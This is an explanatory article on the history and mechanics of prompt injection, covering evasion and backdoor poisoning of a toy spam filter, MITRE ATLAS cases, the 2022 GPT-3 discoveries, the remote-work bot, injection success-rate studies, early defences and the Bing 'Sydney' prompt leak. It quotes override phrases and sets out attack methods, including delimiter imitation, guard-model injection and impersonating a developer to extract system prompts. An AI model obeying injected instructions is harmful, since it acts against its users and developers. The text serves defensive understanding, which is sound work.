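# Prompt injection: how an attack on language-model applications was found, recorded and measured

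## How a language-model application can be given false instructions

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker writes an instruction into text that the developer meant the model only to process, such as a document to summarise or a sentence to translate, and the model follows the instruction. The attacker needs no stolen password or programming skill, because the instruction is written in ordinary language. The name dates from 2022, when developers had begun to build products on OpenAI's GPT-3, and the attack has since spread to search engines, email programs and coding tools that use language models.

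A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes its input as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), computes which token is likely to come next, appends one and repeats. On its own it can only produce text. Developers make it useful by building it into a language-model application, which is software that assembles an input (the prompt) from several sources, sends it to the model and uses the output. Customer-service chatbots, translation services and assistants that read a person's email all work this way.

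### One prompt, several authors

The prompt usually opens with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a financial assistant whose developer tells it to be helpful and concise. The user's question follows. If the question concerns a company's cash flow, the application may search a store of documents and copy the passages it finds into the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Other applications give the model tools, functions it can call to read a file, send an email or run code. An agent is an application in which the model chooses and carries out such actions, often many in a row. The application adds the result of each action to the prompt before the model picks the next.

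OpenAI (2025) published the complete format in which its gpt-oss models receive all this, with a question about the weather in San Francisco as an example. The application first writes a message with the current date and some settings. Next comes the developer's message (usually called the system prompt), which asks for a friendly tone and lists the available functions. The user's question follows, and then a marker that opens the model's turn. The model writes a request to call the weather function for San Francisco and stops. The application, an ordinary program, runs the function and adds the result (sunny, 20 degrees) to the end of the text. It then sends the whole text to the model again, including the model's own working notes, and the model writes its reply.

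By that point the prompt contains text from OpenAI, the developer, the user, the model and a weather service. The weather service supplied only two values, but a tool that opens a web page or an inbox supplies whatever text people have written there.

The format labels each message with special tokens that mark where it begins and ends, and with a role name that records whether it came from the developer, the user or a tool. According to OpenAI, when instructions conflict, the models give the developer priority over the user and put tool results last. But the labels are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers who run such models, states, "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens". Two chat models built from the same base model can use entirely different markers. If a program leaves out the marker that opens the model's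 turn, some models continue the user's message instead of answering it. A model learns the roles as conventions in training, and no separate mechanism enforces them.

Tokens also carry no record of where they came from. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) explain in *ASIDE* that a conventional model first turns each token into a fixed list of numbers, its embedding, and that a given word has the same embedding in a system prompt as in a stranger's email. The model has to work out from context whether a passage is an instruction to follow or just text to process, and context can mislead it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer where a passage came from more from its style than from its role label.

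### An instruction inside a text to translate

A translation service is about the simplest application that can be given false instructions. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, described one that consists of a single line from the developer asking for a translation, followed by the user's text. GPT-3 translated a sentence about a dog that protects the living room from chickens. Riley Goodside, who was experimenting with the model, instead entered an instruction to ignore the directions above and give a short boast as the translation, and GPT-3 returned the boast. Goodside then added a warning to the developer's instructions, saying that the text might contain directions designed to trick the model and that it must ignore them and go on translating. GPT-3 still returned the boast.

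GPT-3 should have translated the sentence into French, including its command to disregard the directions above. A human translator would have done this easily, because a translator can tell the client's instructions from the text to be translated. GPT-3 received two requests in plain English, one below the other, with a quotation mark between them. The developer could not have solved the problem by banning commands from the input, because people have good reasons to translate sentences that contain them.

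The following year, Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection*, repeated the experiment with an application that required its answer in a fixed data format, with one field for the French translation and another for the language of the original. The user's text asked the model to reply like an eighteenth-century pirate, and the model returned pirate English in the fields the developer had specified. The injection had replaced the task but left the formatting rules in place, so a program that checked only the reply's format would not have detected the attack. OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, accepted the system prompt separately from the user's text, but after some experimentation Willison got it to produce pirate English too.

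### Why a database can keep commands and data apart

Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, which exploits a similar flaw that programmers already knew about. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. A carelessly written website builds its query by joining two strings, a fixed command to look up a user and the name that a visitor typed into a form. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can end the lookup and add another command, such as one that deletes the table of users, and the database will execute it.

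The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the programmer writes the command with a placeholder for the name and passes the name to the database separately. The database then treats the name as a value, even if it reads like a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with the developer's instructions in one parameter and named blocks of data in others. One GPT-3 variant already accepted an instruction and an input separately, but injections in the input still worked. By April 2023 Willison had added a note to the article saying that such a separation looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the architecture then in use.

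NIST also compares prompt injection to SQL injection and attributes both to the same flaw. Applications do not give the model data and instructions separately, so an attacker can send instructions through the channel meant for data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C agrees that the two are similar but thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads web developers to expect an equivalent fix. A database engine treats commands and values differently, and parameterised queries enforce that difference, but a language model processes all text by predicting the next token. Filters, special training and markers around the data are attempts to add a distinction that the model itself lacks.

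David C prefers an older comparison, the "confused deputy". This is a program with privileges that someone without them gets to act on their behalf. Engineers can normally fix a confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting what a successful injection can do. Researchers have not settled whether better training or a new architecture could remove the flaw altogether.

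*ASIDE* proposes a new architecture in which the application labels every token as instruction or data before the model processes it. An instruction token keeps its usual embedding. For a data token, the model takes the numbers of the embedding in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). The same word therefore has a different vector depending on its role, and ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to use the difference. The rotation adds no parameters. Zverev and colleagues tried this on six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and compared them with versions that had only markers and a written explanation of which part was data. On one benchmark of instructions hidden in text, the share of successful attacks fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent, averaged across the models, and on another it fell from 45 to 36 percent.

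This improvement required no training on examples of attacks, but the method is still much less reliable than a parameterised query, which works whatever the visitor types. The method also requires the application to identify beforehand which text is data. An email program can do this for incoming mail, but a general chatbot often cannot, because people paste a letter and a request about the letter into the same message.

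### Who attacks whom

In a direct prompt injection, an application's user attacks its developer, as in the translation example. The user overrides the developer's instructions, perhaps to read the system prompt or to get a service the developer never meant to offer. Willison advises developers to treat the system prompt as public and not to waste effort hiding it.

In an indirect prompt injection, the user becomes the target, and the attacker is a third party who wrote something the application reads. David C describes recruitment software that asks a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. Without having access to the recruiter's system, a candidate adds hidden text to the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter uses the software as usual and sees an ordinary document with a good score. NIST defines the attack by the attacker's ability to change outside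 material, such as a web page, email or file, that later enters the prompt. When the target is an agent, people also call the attack agent hijacking.

The same sentence can be used in both attacks, but in practice they differ in whose permissions the attacker uses. Someone who injects instructions into their own assistant gains little if the developer has limited the assistant to what that person may already see and do. If an assistant follows instructions in a stranger's email, however, the stranger acts with the permissions of the inbox's owner.

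A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output that its safety training is meant to prevent. Specialists disagree about whether jailbreaks count as prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, separates the two because developers who confuse them tend to see prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model's maker and not as their own problem.

### What determines the harm

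The damage an injection can do depends mainly on what data the developer lets the application read, what actions it lets the application take, and what channels the application can use to send data out.

Prompt injection is least harmful when a chatbot can only reply, and only to the person typing. If that person gets it to talk like a pirate, the developer merely looks foolish. The risk grows somewhat when the chatbot reads outside material, because its reply may then pass a stranger's words to a user who trusts them. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, warns that a manipulated assistant can persuade people to download something, share information or click on a link, though a person still has to act before any harm occurs.

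An assistant that handles email removes that step. Willison's example was a prototype that Justin Alvey had shown in March 2023, which listened to spoken requests, searched Alvey's inbox and sent replies. Suppose the owner of such an assistant asks what has arrived today. The application fetches the new messages and adds their text to the prompt. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward other messages to an outside address and then delete the evidence. If the model follows that instruction, it writes a request to the email tool in the same form it would use for a request from the owner. The program that runs the tool cannot distinguish between the two, and the owner may never see the stranger's message.

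David C suggests estimating the worst case by imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool the application can call. The article also includes a remedy from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is to give a model no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email could not then forward anything from the inbox. It would also be less capable, since acting on incoming mail is much of what people want from such an assistant.

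Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An application with all three can leak private data to anyone who can get text into it. An email assistant has all three, because the inbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the assistant can send messages. Other ways of sending data out are easier to overlook. A program that loads an image from an outside server, or shows the user a link to click, can leak information through the web address. Users can also create the trifecta without noticing by connecting tools from different suppliers, such as one that reads private files and another that fetches web pages. No supplier controls the combination, even if each has secured its own product.

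Removing any one of the capabilities therefore prevents the theft, even if the injection succeeds. Willison considers the outgoing channel the easiest to give up, since an assistant without private data or outside content is of little use. OpenAI restricted this channel in Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that it began rolling out to personal accounts in June 2026. The setting limits network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Injected instructions can still enter the prompt, and OpenAI warns that a web page or an uploaded file can still distort an answer. Willison welcomed the setting because it relies on fixed rules rather than on a model that an attacker could manipulate, but he also took its existence as a sign that ChatGPT's default settings lack robust protection against a determined attacker.

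Closing the outgoing channel does not protect the recruiter from the candidate with the doctored CV. The candidate is trying to influence the score that the application already shows the recruiter, so the attack works without sending data anywhere else.

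## Evasion and poisoning, the attacks catalogued before 2022

The candidate with the doctored CV wants software to misjudge a document, and people were trying to do that long before language models read CVs. Academic researchers had warned since 2004 that attackers could compromise machine-learning systems, according to Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020). These systems learn their rules from examples, which an attacker can exploit in two main ways. Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model misjudges it. Poisoning means tampering with the model's training data. Both terms were in use well before "prompt injection", and NIST listed them among the keywords of a draft taxonomy in 2019.

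NIST's example of evasion is markings on a stop sign that make a driverless car read it as a speed limit sign. Its example of poisoning is abusive language slipped into the conversations a chatbot learns from, so that the chatbot treats such language as normal. A spam filter is a simpler example, small enough to work through by hand.

### A filter with three features

Suppose a filter counts three things in each email: promotional words such as "free", links, and office words such as "agenda". The developer trains it on six spam emails and six legitimate ones. The spam emails contain on average 6 promotional words, 4 links and 2 office words, and the legitimate emails contain 2, 2 and 4. The filter treats a new email as spam if its three counts lie closer to the spam average than to the legitimate average. With these numbers, the rule reduces to a score:

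score = 2 × promotional words + links − office words

The average spam email scores 14 and the average legitimate one scores 2. The threshold is halfway between them, so the filter blocks anything that scores 8 or more. A spammer's new email has 5 promotional words, 2 links and 2 office words, so it scores 10 and the filter blocks it.

Researchers usually write evasion as an optimisation problem. Let *x* be the input, *y* its correct label, *f* the model and *δ* the attacker's change. A loss function *L* measures how wrong the model's output is. The attacker looks for the change that solves

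maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

where ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change and *ε* is the largest size allowed. Without a limit the problem would be trivial, since the spammer could replace the advertisement with a genuine office memo, which would get through and sell nothing.

For the spam filter, suppose the size of a change is the largest change in any one count, and *ε* is 1. The spammer can then lower the score most by shifting every count by one in the direction that lowers it, which means deleting a promotional word, deleting a link and adding an office word. The counts become 4, 1 and 3, the score falls from 10 to 6, and the email gets through. No single edit would have been enough, because deleting the promotional word alone would have lowered the score only to 8, and either of the other edits alone only to 9.

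For any linear filter, the largest drop is *ε* times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which here is 1 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 4. That sum grows with the number of features. In a model with a thousand features, each with a weight of 1 or −1, changing every feature by just 0.01 could move the score by 10. An image has many thousands of pixels, so an attacker can spread a change across it that no viewer would see. MITRE's *Case Studies Page* describes a test in which Microsoft's security staff attacked a new Microsoft product in this way. An automated system kept adjusting a picture, with changes the human eye could not notice, until the model misread it.

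The size limit is more a convenience for researchers than a rule attackers follow. A sticker on a stop sign, for example, is visible to anyone. An attacker must preserve the input's purpose, so spam must still advertise and a malicious program must still run. In 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber found a string that, when appended to a malicious file, got the file past Cylance's antivirus model. The string could be conspicuous because no person was going to read the file.

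### Moving the boundary

The spammer could also change the filter instead of the email. Many email services train their filters on emails that users mark as "not spam". Suppose the spammer opens accounts with one, sends them two emails with 10 promotional words, 6 links and no office words each, and marks both as legitimate. At the next training run, the developer has eight emails labelled legitimate instead of six, and their average shifts from (2, 2, 4) to (4, 3, 3).

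| | Before poisoning | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average spam email | (6, 4, 2) | (6, 4, 2) |
| Average "legitimate" email | (2, 2, 4) | (4, 3, 3) |
| Threshold | 8 | 11 |
| Spammer's email, score 10 | blocked | delivered |

The formula for the score happens to stay the same, but the point halfway between the two averages now scores 11, so the spammer's original email reaches the inbox unedited. Any other email that scores from 8 to just under 11 also gets through, whoever sent it. The filter still blocks the average spam email, and even the two planted ones, which score 26, so a quick test might not reveal the change.

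Two emails out of fourteen is a large share of the training data, and a filter trained on millions would be harder to shift this way. But attackers can choose their examples more cleverly than this spammer did. Alina Oprea, a co-author of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, said in 2024 that a few dozen training samples, a very small percentage of the whole set, can be enough.

The spammer's two emails make the filter worse for everyone. Other poisoners want an error that benefits only them, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) lists targeted and backdoor poisoning as separate attacks. In targeted poisoning, the attacker chooses particular inputs in advance, such as the emails of one company, and plants examples that make the model misjudge those inputs but still handle the rest correctly. The three-feature filter is too simple for this, since its only boundary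 is a flat surface, and moving it to admit one email admits others too. A more flexible boundary can bend around a single case.

In backdoor poisoning, the attacker plants a trigger, a feature that rarely occurs by chance, in the training data so that the model learns to react to it. The attacker can later add the trigger to any input. Suppose the filter also counts the word "marzipan", which none of the original twelve emails contains. This time the spammer plants two harmless emails with the usual legitimate counts of 2, 2 and 4, but with "marzipan" eight times in each. After training, the filter subtracts one point for every "marzipan", and its threshold is 7. The spammer's email still scores 10, so the filter blocks it. Adding "marzipan" four times lowers the score to 6, and the email gets through.

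Ordinary spam does not contain the word "marzipan", so the filter would perform much as before in the developer's tests. Checking the labels would not help either, because both planted emails really are legitimate.

A poisoner has to alter the model only once to affect every later user, whereas an evader has to alter each input. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) notes in its entry on training-data poisoning that the resulting behaviour may persist in a model after the poisoned data is no longer accessible. In the spam example, deleting the two emails would not change the filter until the developer retrained it.

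Poisoning therefore happens during a model's training, and evasion happens during its use. The distinction is less clear when a system keeps learning from its users, as the spam filter did through its "not spam" button, because those users also supply its training data.

### From a threat matrix to ATLAS

Most of this knowledge was in academic papers, and the people who defend company networks were not reading them. Microsoft surveyed 28 businesses and found that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Security analysts in particular tended to see the risk as futuristic. On 22 October 2020, Microsoft and MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix to give those analysts a catalogue in a familiar format. Eleven other organisations contributed, including IBM, NVIDIA, Bosch and the University of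 Toronto.

The form came from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks, which dates from 2015. ATT&CK is a large table in which each column is a tactic, the attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a network or stealing data. The entries below each tactic are techniques, or ways to achieve that aim, such as phishing. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* cited a survey in which more than 80 percent of companies used ATT&CK in their security work.

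An ordinary vulnerability belongs to a specific piece of software or hardware, and the supplier can usually patch it. The new catalogue used the same layout, but the weaknesses it listed came from inherent limitations of the learning algorithms, according to MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix*. The toy filter, for example, computes its averages and scores exactly as the developer intended, so there is no programming error to patch.

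Some of the early publicity overstated the threat. Microsoft quoted a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that, through 2022, 30 percent of all attacks on AI would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial inputs. The project's introduction gave the figure as 30 percent of all cyberattacks, a far larger claim. In an interview that MITRE published for the launch, its chief futurist, Charles Clancy, repeated a power-industry saying that squirrels are the electric grid's most dangerous adversaries, and said the risks of AI were often overstated.

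More contributors joined for the second version, including McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Citadel AI. According to Eidson's *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*, the partners wanted a stronger name to encourage wider adoption and chose ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. Eidson dates the new version to spring 2021, and the ATLAS website launched in June, according to the project's release notes.

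MITRE (2021) counted 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies in that first release. MITRE took 14 of the tactics from ATT&CK. The other two were specific to machine learning and covered gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for instance by training a copy to practise on. ATLAS was much smaller than ATT&CK, whose April 2021 edition contained 185 techniques for company networks alone.

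### The first thirteen cases

MITRE wanted to base the catalogue on attacks that had worked against systems in commercial use. But it now labels nine of the thirteen cases as exercises, in which researchers or a company's own testers carried out the attack, and only four as incidents. One of those four hardly counts as an attack on a model, since MITRE itself noted that it involved no machine-learning technique. A security researcher got into the code repository of Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, because a misconfiguration let anyone register an account.

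The case closest to the toy filter is a 2019 exercise in which Will Pearce and Nick Landers of Silent Break Security evaded Proofpoint's email protection. Proofpoint's model scored the words of each email and treated a low total as spam, the reverse of the toy filter's scale. Unlike the imaginary spammer, Pearce and Landers did not know the weights, but Proofpoint included its scores in the headers of the emails it processed. They trained an imitation of the filter on those scores and studied it to learn which words the real filter scored highly. They could then write malicious emails that the real filter let through. The flaw is recorded as CVE-2019-20634 in the public CVE register of software vulnerabilities.

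Microsoft concluded from such cases that thieves often copy a model to help them evade the original, rather than to own a copy. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore gives limited protection if outsiders can observe enough of its answers.

The best-known early case of poisoning is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to entertain young adults in the United States. Tay used its conversations as training data, so any Twitter user could contribute to that data without breaking into anything. A group that MITRE identifies as users of the forum 4chan coordinated a flood of abusive tweets, and Tay began to send similar abuse to other people. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours and apologised.

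In another incident, researchers at McAfee noticed a surge in reports of one family of ransomware and traced it to many altered copies of a single file on VirusTotal, a malware-sharing service. Several security companies had begun to classify these files as ransomware, even though most of the copies would not run. MITRE records the incident as poisoning of the data used to train detection models, but nobody identified the person responsible, so the motive is unknown.

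The most costly of the thirteen cases was a fraud in China. Two people used manipulated video to get past a tax system's face-recognition check, then issued invoices through a shell company. MITRE puts their takings at $77 million. It classes the case as evasion, although the pair supplied a false input rather than making a small change to a genuine one.

### Models with a right answer

In the formula for evasion, *y* is the correct label, such as whether an email is spam or whether a face belongs to the account holder. The attacker succeeds when the model gives a wrong answer to the question its developer built it to answer. A spam filter can still only deliver an email or block it, whatever the input.

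Later catalogues still reflect this assumption. MITRE's current entry for evading a model applies only to predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast, while its entry for training-data poisoning also covers systems that generate text and systems that take actions. Vassilev and colleagues divide the two attacks in much the same way. Poisoning extends easily to language models because they also have training data.

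The first thirteen cases included language software, but none showed it following instructions in its input. OpenAI's GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3, was listed because researchers at Brown University had reproduced it before OpenAI released the full version. In another case, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an imitation of commercial translation services and used it to find inputs that the real services mishandled. Google Translate and Systran swapped particular words, produced vulgar language or dropped whole sentences. These were all translation errors. When Riley Goodside gave GPT-3 a sentence to translate two years later, it followed the instructions in the sentence instead of translating it.

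## Discovery and naming in 2022

Jonathan Cefalu had noticed this behaviour four months before Goodside and reported it to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 as "command injection". Cefalu worked at Preamble, a Californian AI-safety company, which later gave its account in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Cefalu found the behaviour while giving classification tasks to text-davinci-002, then the most capable version of GPT-3, and emailed OpenAI the same day. OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples on 4 May and suggestions for reducing the risk on 19 May.

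Preamble then kept quiet about the flaw, following the usual security practice of "responsible disclosure", in which a researcher tells the supplier privately and gives it time to issue a fix before telling anyone else. Preamble later wrote in *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* that GPT-3 had no quick, easy fix, and that the flaw was still there months later when other people found it. In the meantime, developers kept building products on GPT-3 without being warned.

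The term "prompt injection" appeared in public on 13 May, ten days after Cefalu's email, when the Twitter user @himbodhisattva asked whether services that wrap GPT-3 were open to an equivalent of SQL injection, "like, a prompt-injection attack?" The tweet suggested getting the model to repeat its original instructions but included no demonstration. That September, strangers got a real product to do this. Willison found the tweet years later and credited its author with coining the term "four months before I did".

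### September 2022

The first paper on the flaw, *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2022), came out on 5 September. Rodriguez Cefalu and others at Preamble supplied the idea, and Hezekiah Branch of Tufts University ran the experiments. They described the attack using the terminology of evasion, and much of the paper is about how to measure the smallness of the change to the input.

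The researchers wrote 40 instructions that told a model to disregard its task and put an item in a wrong category. In the GPT-3 example they published, the model gave the wrong category a probability nearly 14 percentage points higher than the right one. They also tested three older models and reported success on 42.5 percent of the examples with BERT and 67.5 percent with both RoBERTa and ALBERT. Those figures are hard to interpret because the older models fill in a missing word and were not trained to follow instructions. The injected word may have become more likely just because it appeared nearby.

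Goodside, a data scientist at Copy.ai, posted the translation examples on 11 or 12 September, depending on the time zone. Willison followed with an article on the 12th. He proposed "prompt injection" as the obvious name, apparently unaware of the May tweet, and argued that the trick was a security hole in any software that pasted a user's text into a prompt.

Preamble made its report public on 22 September. The next day, in a comment on the blog Schneier on Security (2022), Cefalu explained that the flaw was already in the news and that people had used it against a real system. Cefalu also claimed to be "the researcher who first discovered this issue".

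That December, Selvi (2022) wrote in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, an article for the security firm NCC Group, that Cefalu was the first to report the flaw to OpenAI and that Goodside made it public. However, the paper of 5 September had described the attack a week before Goodside did, and had mentioned the report to OpenAI. It was an academic paper about distance measures, and Willison came across it only through a comment on the forum Hacker News. Goodside's examples were short enough to read in a tweet, and anyone with a GPT-3 account could try them.

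Cefalu made the earliest documented report, although the evidence for it is correspondence that Preamble itself published. It is impossible to establish whether anyone had noticed the behaviour earlier, since a user could stumble on it by accident. The user @himbodhisattva was the first known to use the name "prompt injection". Willison came up with the same name independently, and his article brought it into general use.

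### The remote-work bot

Goodside had attacked only a prompt written for the purpose. On 15 September, Twitter users found a running application, the Twitter account of the remote-jobs site Remoteli.io. The account used GPT-3 to reply to anyone who mentioned remote work, and the full text of the person's tweet went into the prompt.

Twitter users began adding instructions that made the remote work bot post nonsense words and ASCII art, and accept responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster, according to Gizmodo's *Users Exploit a Twitter Remote Work Bot to Claim Responsibility*. The bot also accused a US senator of being a serial killer. When someone asked it for a credible threat against the president, it replied that "we will overthrow the president if he does not support remote work". The injection replaced the bot's task but left some of the developer's instructions in force,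 as with the pirate English that Willison later obtained.

One user got the bot to reveal those instructions. The Decoder, a technology news site, reproduced the reply, which described the bot's job as answering tweets "with a positive attitude towards remote work" and writing as "we". This single harmless sentence was the first system prompt publicly leaked from a working product.

The damage was slight. The reports describe no stolen data, lost money or access to the company's other systems, and the bot's only known ability was to post replies. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 352*, an entry in a public register of harm involving AI, lists only the bot's developer, Stephan de Vries, as allegedly harmed. The harm was presumably embarrassment and some risk of losing the account, since The Decoder judged that some of the posts broke Twitter's rules. The false statements about real people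 appeared under the company's name, but readers could see the tweet that had prompted each one.

The database's software lists Microsoft's Tay as a similar incident. Unlike Tay, GPT-3 did not learn from the tweets that remoteli.io passed to it, so each injection affected only one reply, and the next person to mention remote work could still get a cheerful answer.

Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that the case showed how easily the attack spread. People saw a tweet that had worked, changed a few words and tried their own version, which required no programming knowledge. Gizmodo asked OpenAI for comment and received no immediate response.

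### The first systematic study

The September examples showed that the attack could work, but not how often it did. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), published on 17 November, contained the first systematic measurements and won a best-paper award at a workshop on machine-learning safety. Perez and Ribeiro studied two goals that users of the remote-work bot had already achieved. In goal hijacking, the attacker gets the model to abandon its task and print text the attacker chose. In prompt leaking, the attacker gets it to print the developer's instructions.

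Prompt leaking mattered to developers in 2022 because many products were little more than GPT-3 and a well-written prompt. Willison expected that for some startups the prompt would be the valuable part of the business. A leaked prompt could also help an attacker plan a further attack on the same application.

Perez and Ribeiro took 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications, one of which corrected grammar. They wrote a program, PromptInject, that assembled attacks from interchangeable parts, so they could vary one part at a time and compare the results. The success rates below are for goal hijacking. Each is the share of attempts in which the model printed the attacker's text, averaged across the 35 prompts.

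| GPT-3 model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | 13.8% |
| text-babbage-001 | 29.5% |
| text-curie-001 | 23.8% |
| text-davinci-001 | 30.5% |
| text-davinci-002 | 58.6% |

Perez and Ribeiro concluded that more capable models were more vulnerable. The most capable model had by far the highest attack success rate and the least capable had the lowest, but the rate did not rise steadily across the three in between, where curie had a lower rate than the less capable babbage. A plausible explanation for the most capable model's high rate is that a model that is good at following instructions is also good at following an attacker's.

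Prompt leaking was harder. Against text-davinci-002, the success rate ranged from 2.9 percent of attempts with the plainest request to 23.6 percent with the most effective one. Rewording a short sentence raised the number of applications affected from about one of the 35 to about eight. A developer who tested only the plain request would have thought the prompt fairly safe.

The attack's success rate also depended on the text the attacker wanted printed. Text-davinci-002 printed "Kill all humans" in 49.3 percent of attempts, "I hate humans" in 58.6 percent and a harmless phrase in 70 percent. Part of the model's resistance was to ugly language, and that part would not help against an attacker whose text looked innocent. GPT-3 also chose its words partly at random, so an attack that failed once could succeed on a second try. Perez and Ribeiro warned that even unskilled attackers could exploit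 this.

These rates are out of date because newer models have superseded all five. The prompts also came from a page of examples rather than from products in use, where a developer might have added other checks.

### The first remedies

Developers began proposing defences within hours of Goodside's posts. The simplest was to word the instructions more firmly. Goodside had already tried this with a warning about trickery, but it didn't work. Others suggested putting the developer's instruction after the user's text instead of before it. Willison later called this approach a "ludicrous battle of wills" between the developer and the attacker, and a complete waste of time. The attacker has the advantage because the developer must settle on one wording in advance, and the attacker can then try as many inputs against it as necessary.

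Another idea was to mark off the user's text with delimiters, characters that show where it begins and ends. The day after the first examples appeared, Goodside proposed a prompt that put the text in quotation marks, following the rules of a common data format. The prompt worked against the original attack, and GPT-3 translated the attack text into French as intended. Brian Mastenbrook soon got past it with an input that imitated the layout of the developer's prompt.

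Attackers can also use delimiters. Perez and Ribeiro raised the success rate of their attack against text-davinci-002 from 43.6 percent to as much as 58.6 percent by adding a row of separating characters. In 2023 a course that carried OpenAI's logo still taught delimiters as a way to avoid prompt injection, and Willison called that part of the course very misleading.

The third proposal was to use a second model as a guard. It could read the user's text beforehand and reject anything that looked like an attack, or read the first model's output and block it if the task seemed to have changed. Marco Buono responded with an input that told the first model what to print and told the second to report that no injection had occurred. The second model did so, which showed that a guard reading the attacker's text can be injected too.

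David Leppik, a reader of Schneier on Security, thought this might be avoidable, because a detector that could output only yes or no might be easier to train to give honest answers. But an attacker could try to evade such a detector as they would a spam filter, by rewording the text until the answer changed.

Willison (2022) objected in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI* that filters also block innocent text. He gave the example of web forums in the 2000s that tried to stop attackers from posting malicious code by deleting everything that looked like an HTML tag, the markup used to build web pages. This made it impossible for users to discuss HTML. Similarly, a translation service that rejected anything resembling an injection would refuse to translate an article about prompt injection.

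*Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025) describes work from 2022 that built on the attacks of Perez and Ribeiro and gave GPT-3 models extra training to resist them. Before the training, 31 percent of attacks succeeded. Afterwards, almost none succeeded against ada, babbage and curie, the smaller versions of GPT-3, which had been less vulnerable to begin with.

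Willison's main objection was that nobody could prove a defence complete, even if it did well in tests. A test shows only how a model responds to the attacks in that test, and even the makers of a large language model do not understand it well enough to rule out other successful attacks. The programmer known as Glyph pointed out that SQL injection comes from a syntax mistake, which a developer can correct, whereas a prompt has no formal syntax to correct. A new version of the model might also interpret the same prompt differently, so developers would have to repeat their tests with every upgrade.

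Willison concluded that a defence that works 99 percent of the time is no good, because attackers will look for the remaining one percent and tell each other when they find it. This argument concerns guarantees and does not address how much trouble an imperfect filter might save. Willison conceded that 95 percent would be enough for some applications, and that a strange answer hardly matters when it is shown only to the person who provoked it. Cefalu and Willison both wanted models that kept instructions and data apart. Cefalu called this a "Harvard architecture language model", after a type of computer that stores its program and its data in separate memories.

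Until someone built a robust solution, Willison recommended asking a person to approve any dangerous action, and thinking carefully before letting a model post its replies to Twitter or pass them to a program that would run them as code. Willison added that some systems perhaps should not be built at all until then.

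## Instructions hidden in outside content, 2023

In 2022 the attacker was also the application's user. Goodside typed the false instructions into GPT-3, and even the remote-work bot received instructions only from the people it was replying to. That changed in 2023, when companies gave chatbots access to outside material. On 7 February Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot in its search engine, to a limited group of testers. Within months OpenAI offered plugins, add-ons that let ChatGPT open web pages, search for flights or read a person's email. A stranger's text could now enter the prompt when a user asked an ordinary question, so anyone who could publish a web page might be able to instruct someone else's chatbot.

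### The rules of "Sydney"

The first widely reported attack on Bing Chat was still a direct one. The day after the release, Kevin Liu, a Stanford University student, got the chatbot to print the hidden instructions that preceded the conversation, according to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023). The instructions included the code name Sydney for Bing Chat and a rule against disclosing it. Other rules covered song lyrics and hurtful jokes. Willison (2023) quoted a rule requiring Sydney to refuse requests for its rules because they were "confidential and permanent".

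Liu's printout proved little by itself, because a language model can invent a plausible set of instructions when asked. The next day another student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the same list by posing as a developer at OpenAI. By Friday Liu's original wording had stopped working, but Liu soon found another method that worked. On 14 February Microsoft confirmed that the list was genuine and called it "part of an evolving list of controls".

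The leak seems to have done little harm. It revealed how Microsoft wanted its product to behave, but the reports mention no access to other people's conversations or to Microsoft's systems. The code name was already known outside Microsoft. Fortune (2023) found that a user in India had complained about a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney on the company's support forum in November 2022. Microsoft said it had begun testing a chat feature under that name in India in late 2020.

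### An attacker who never talks to the chatbot

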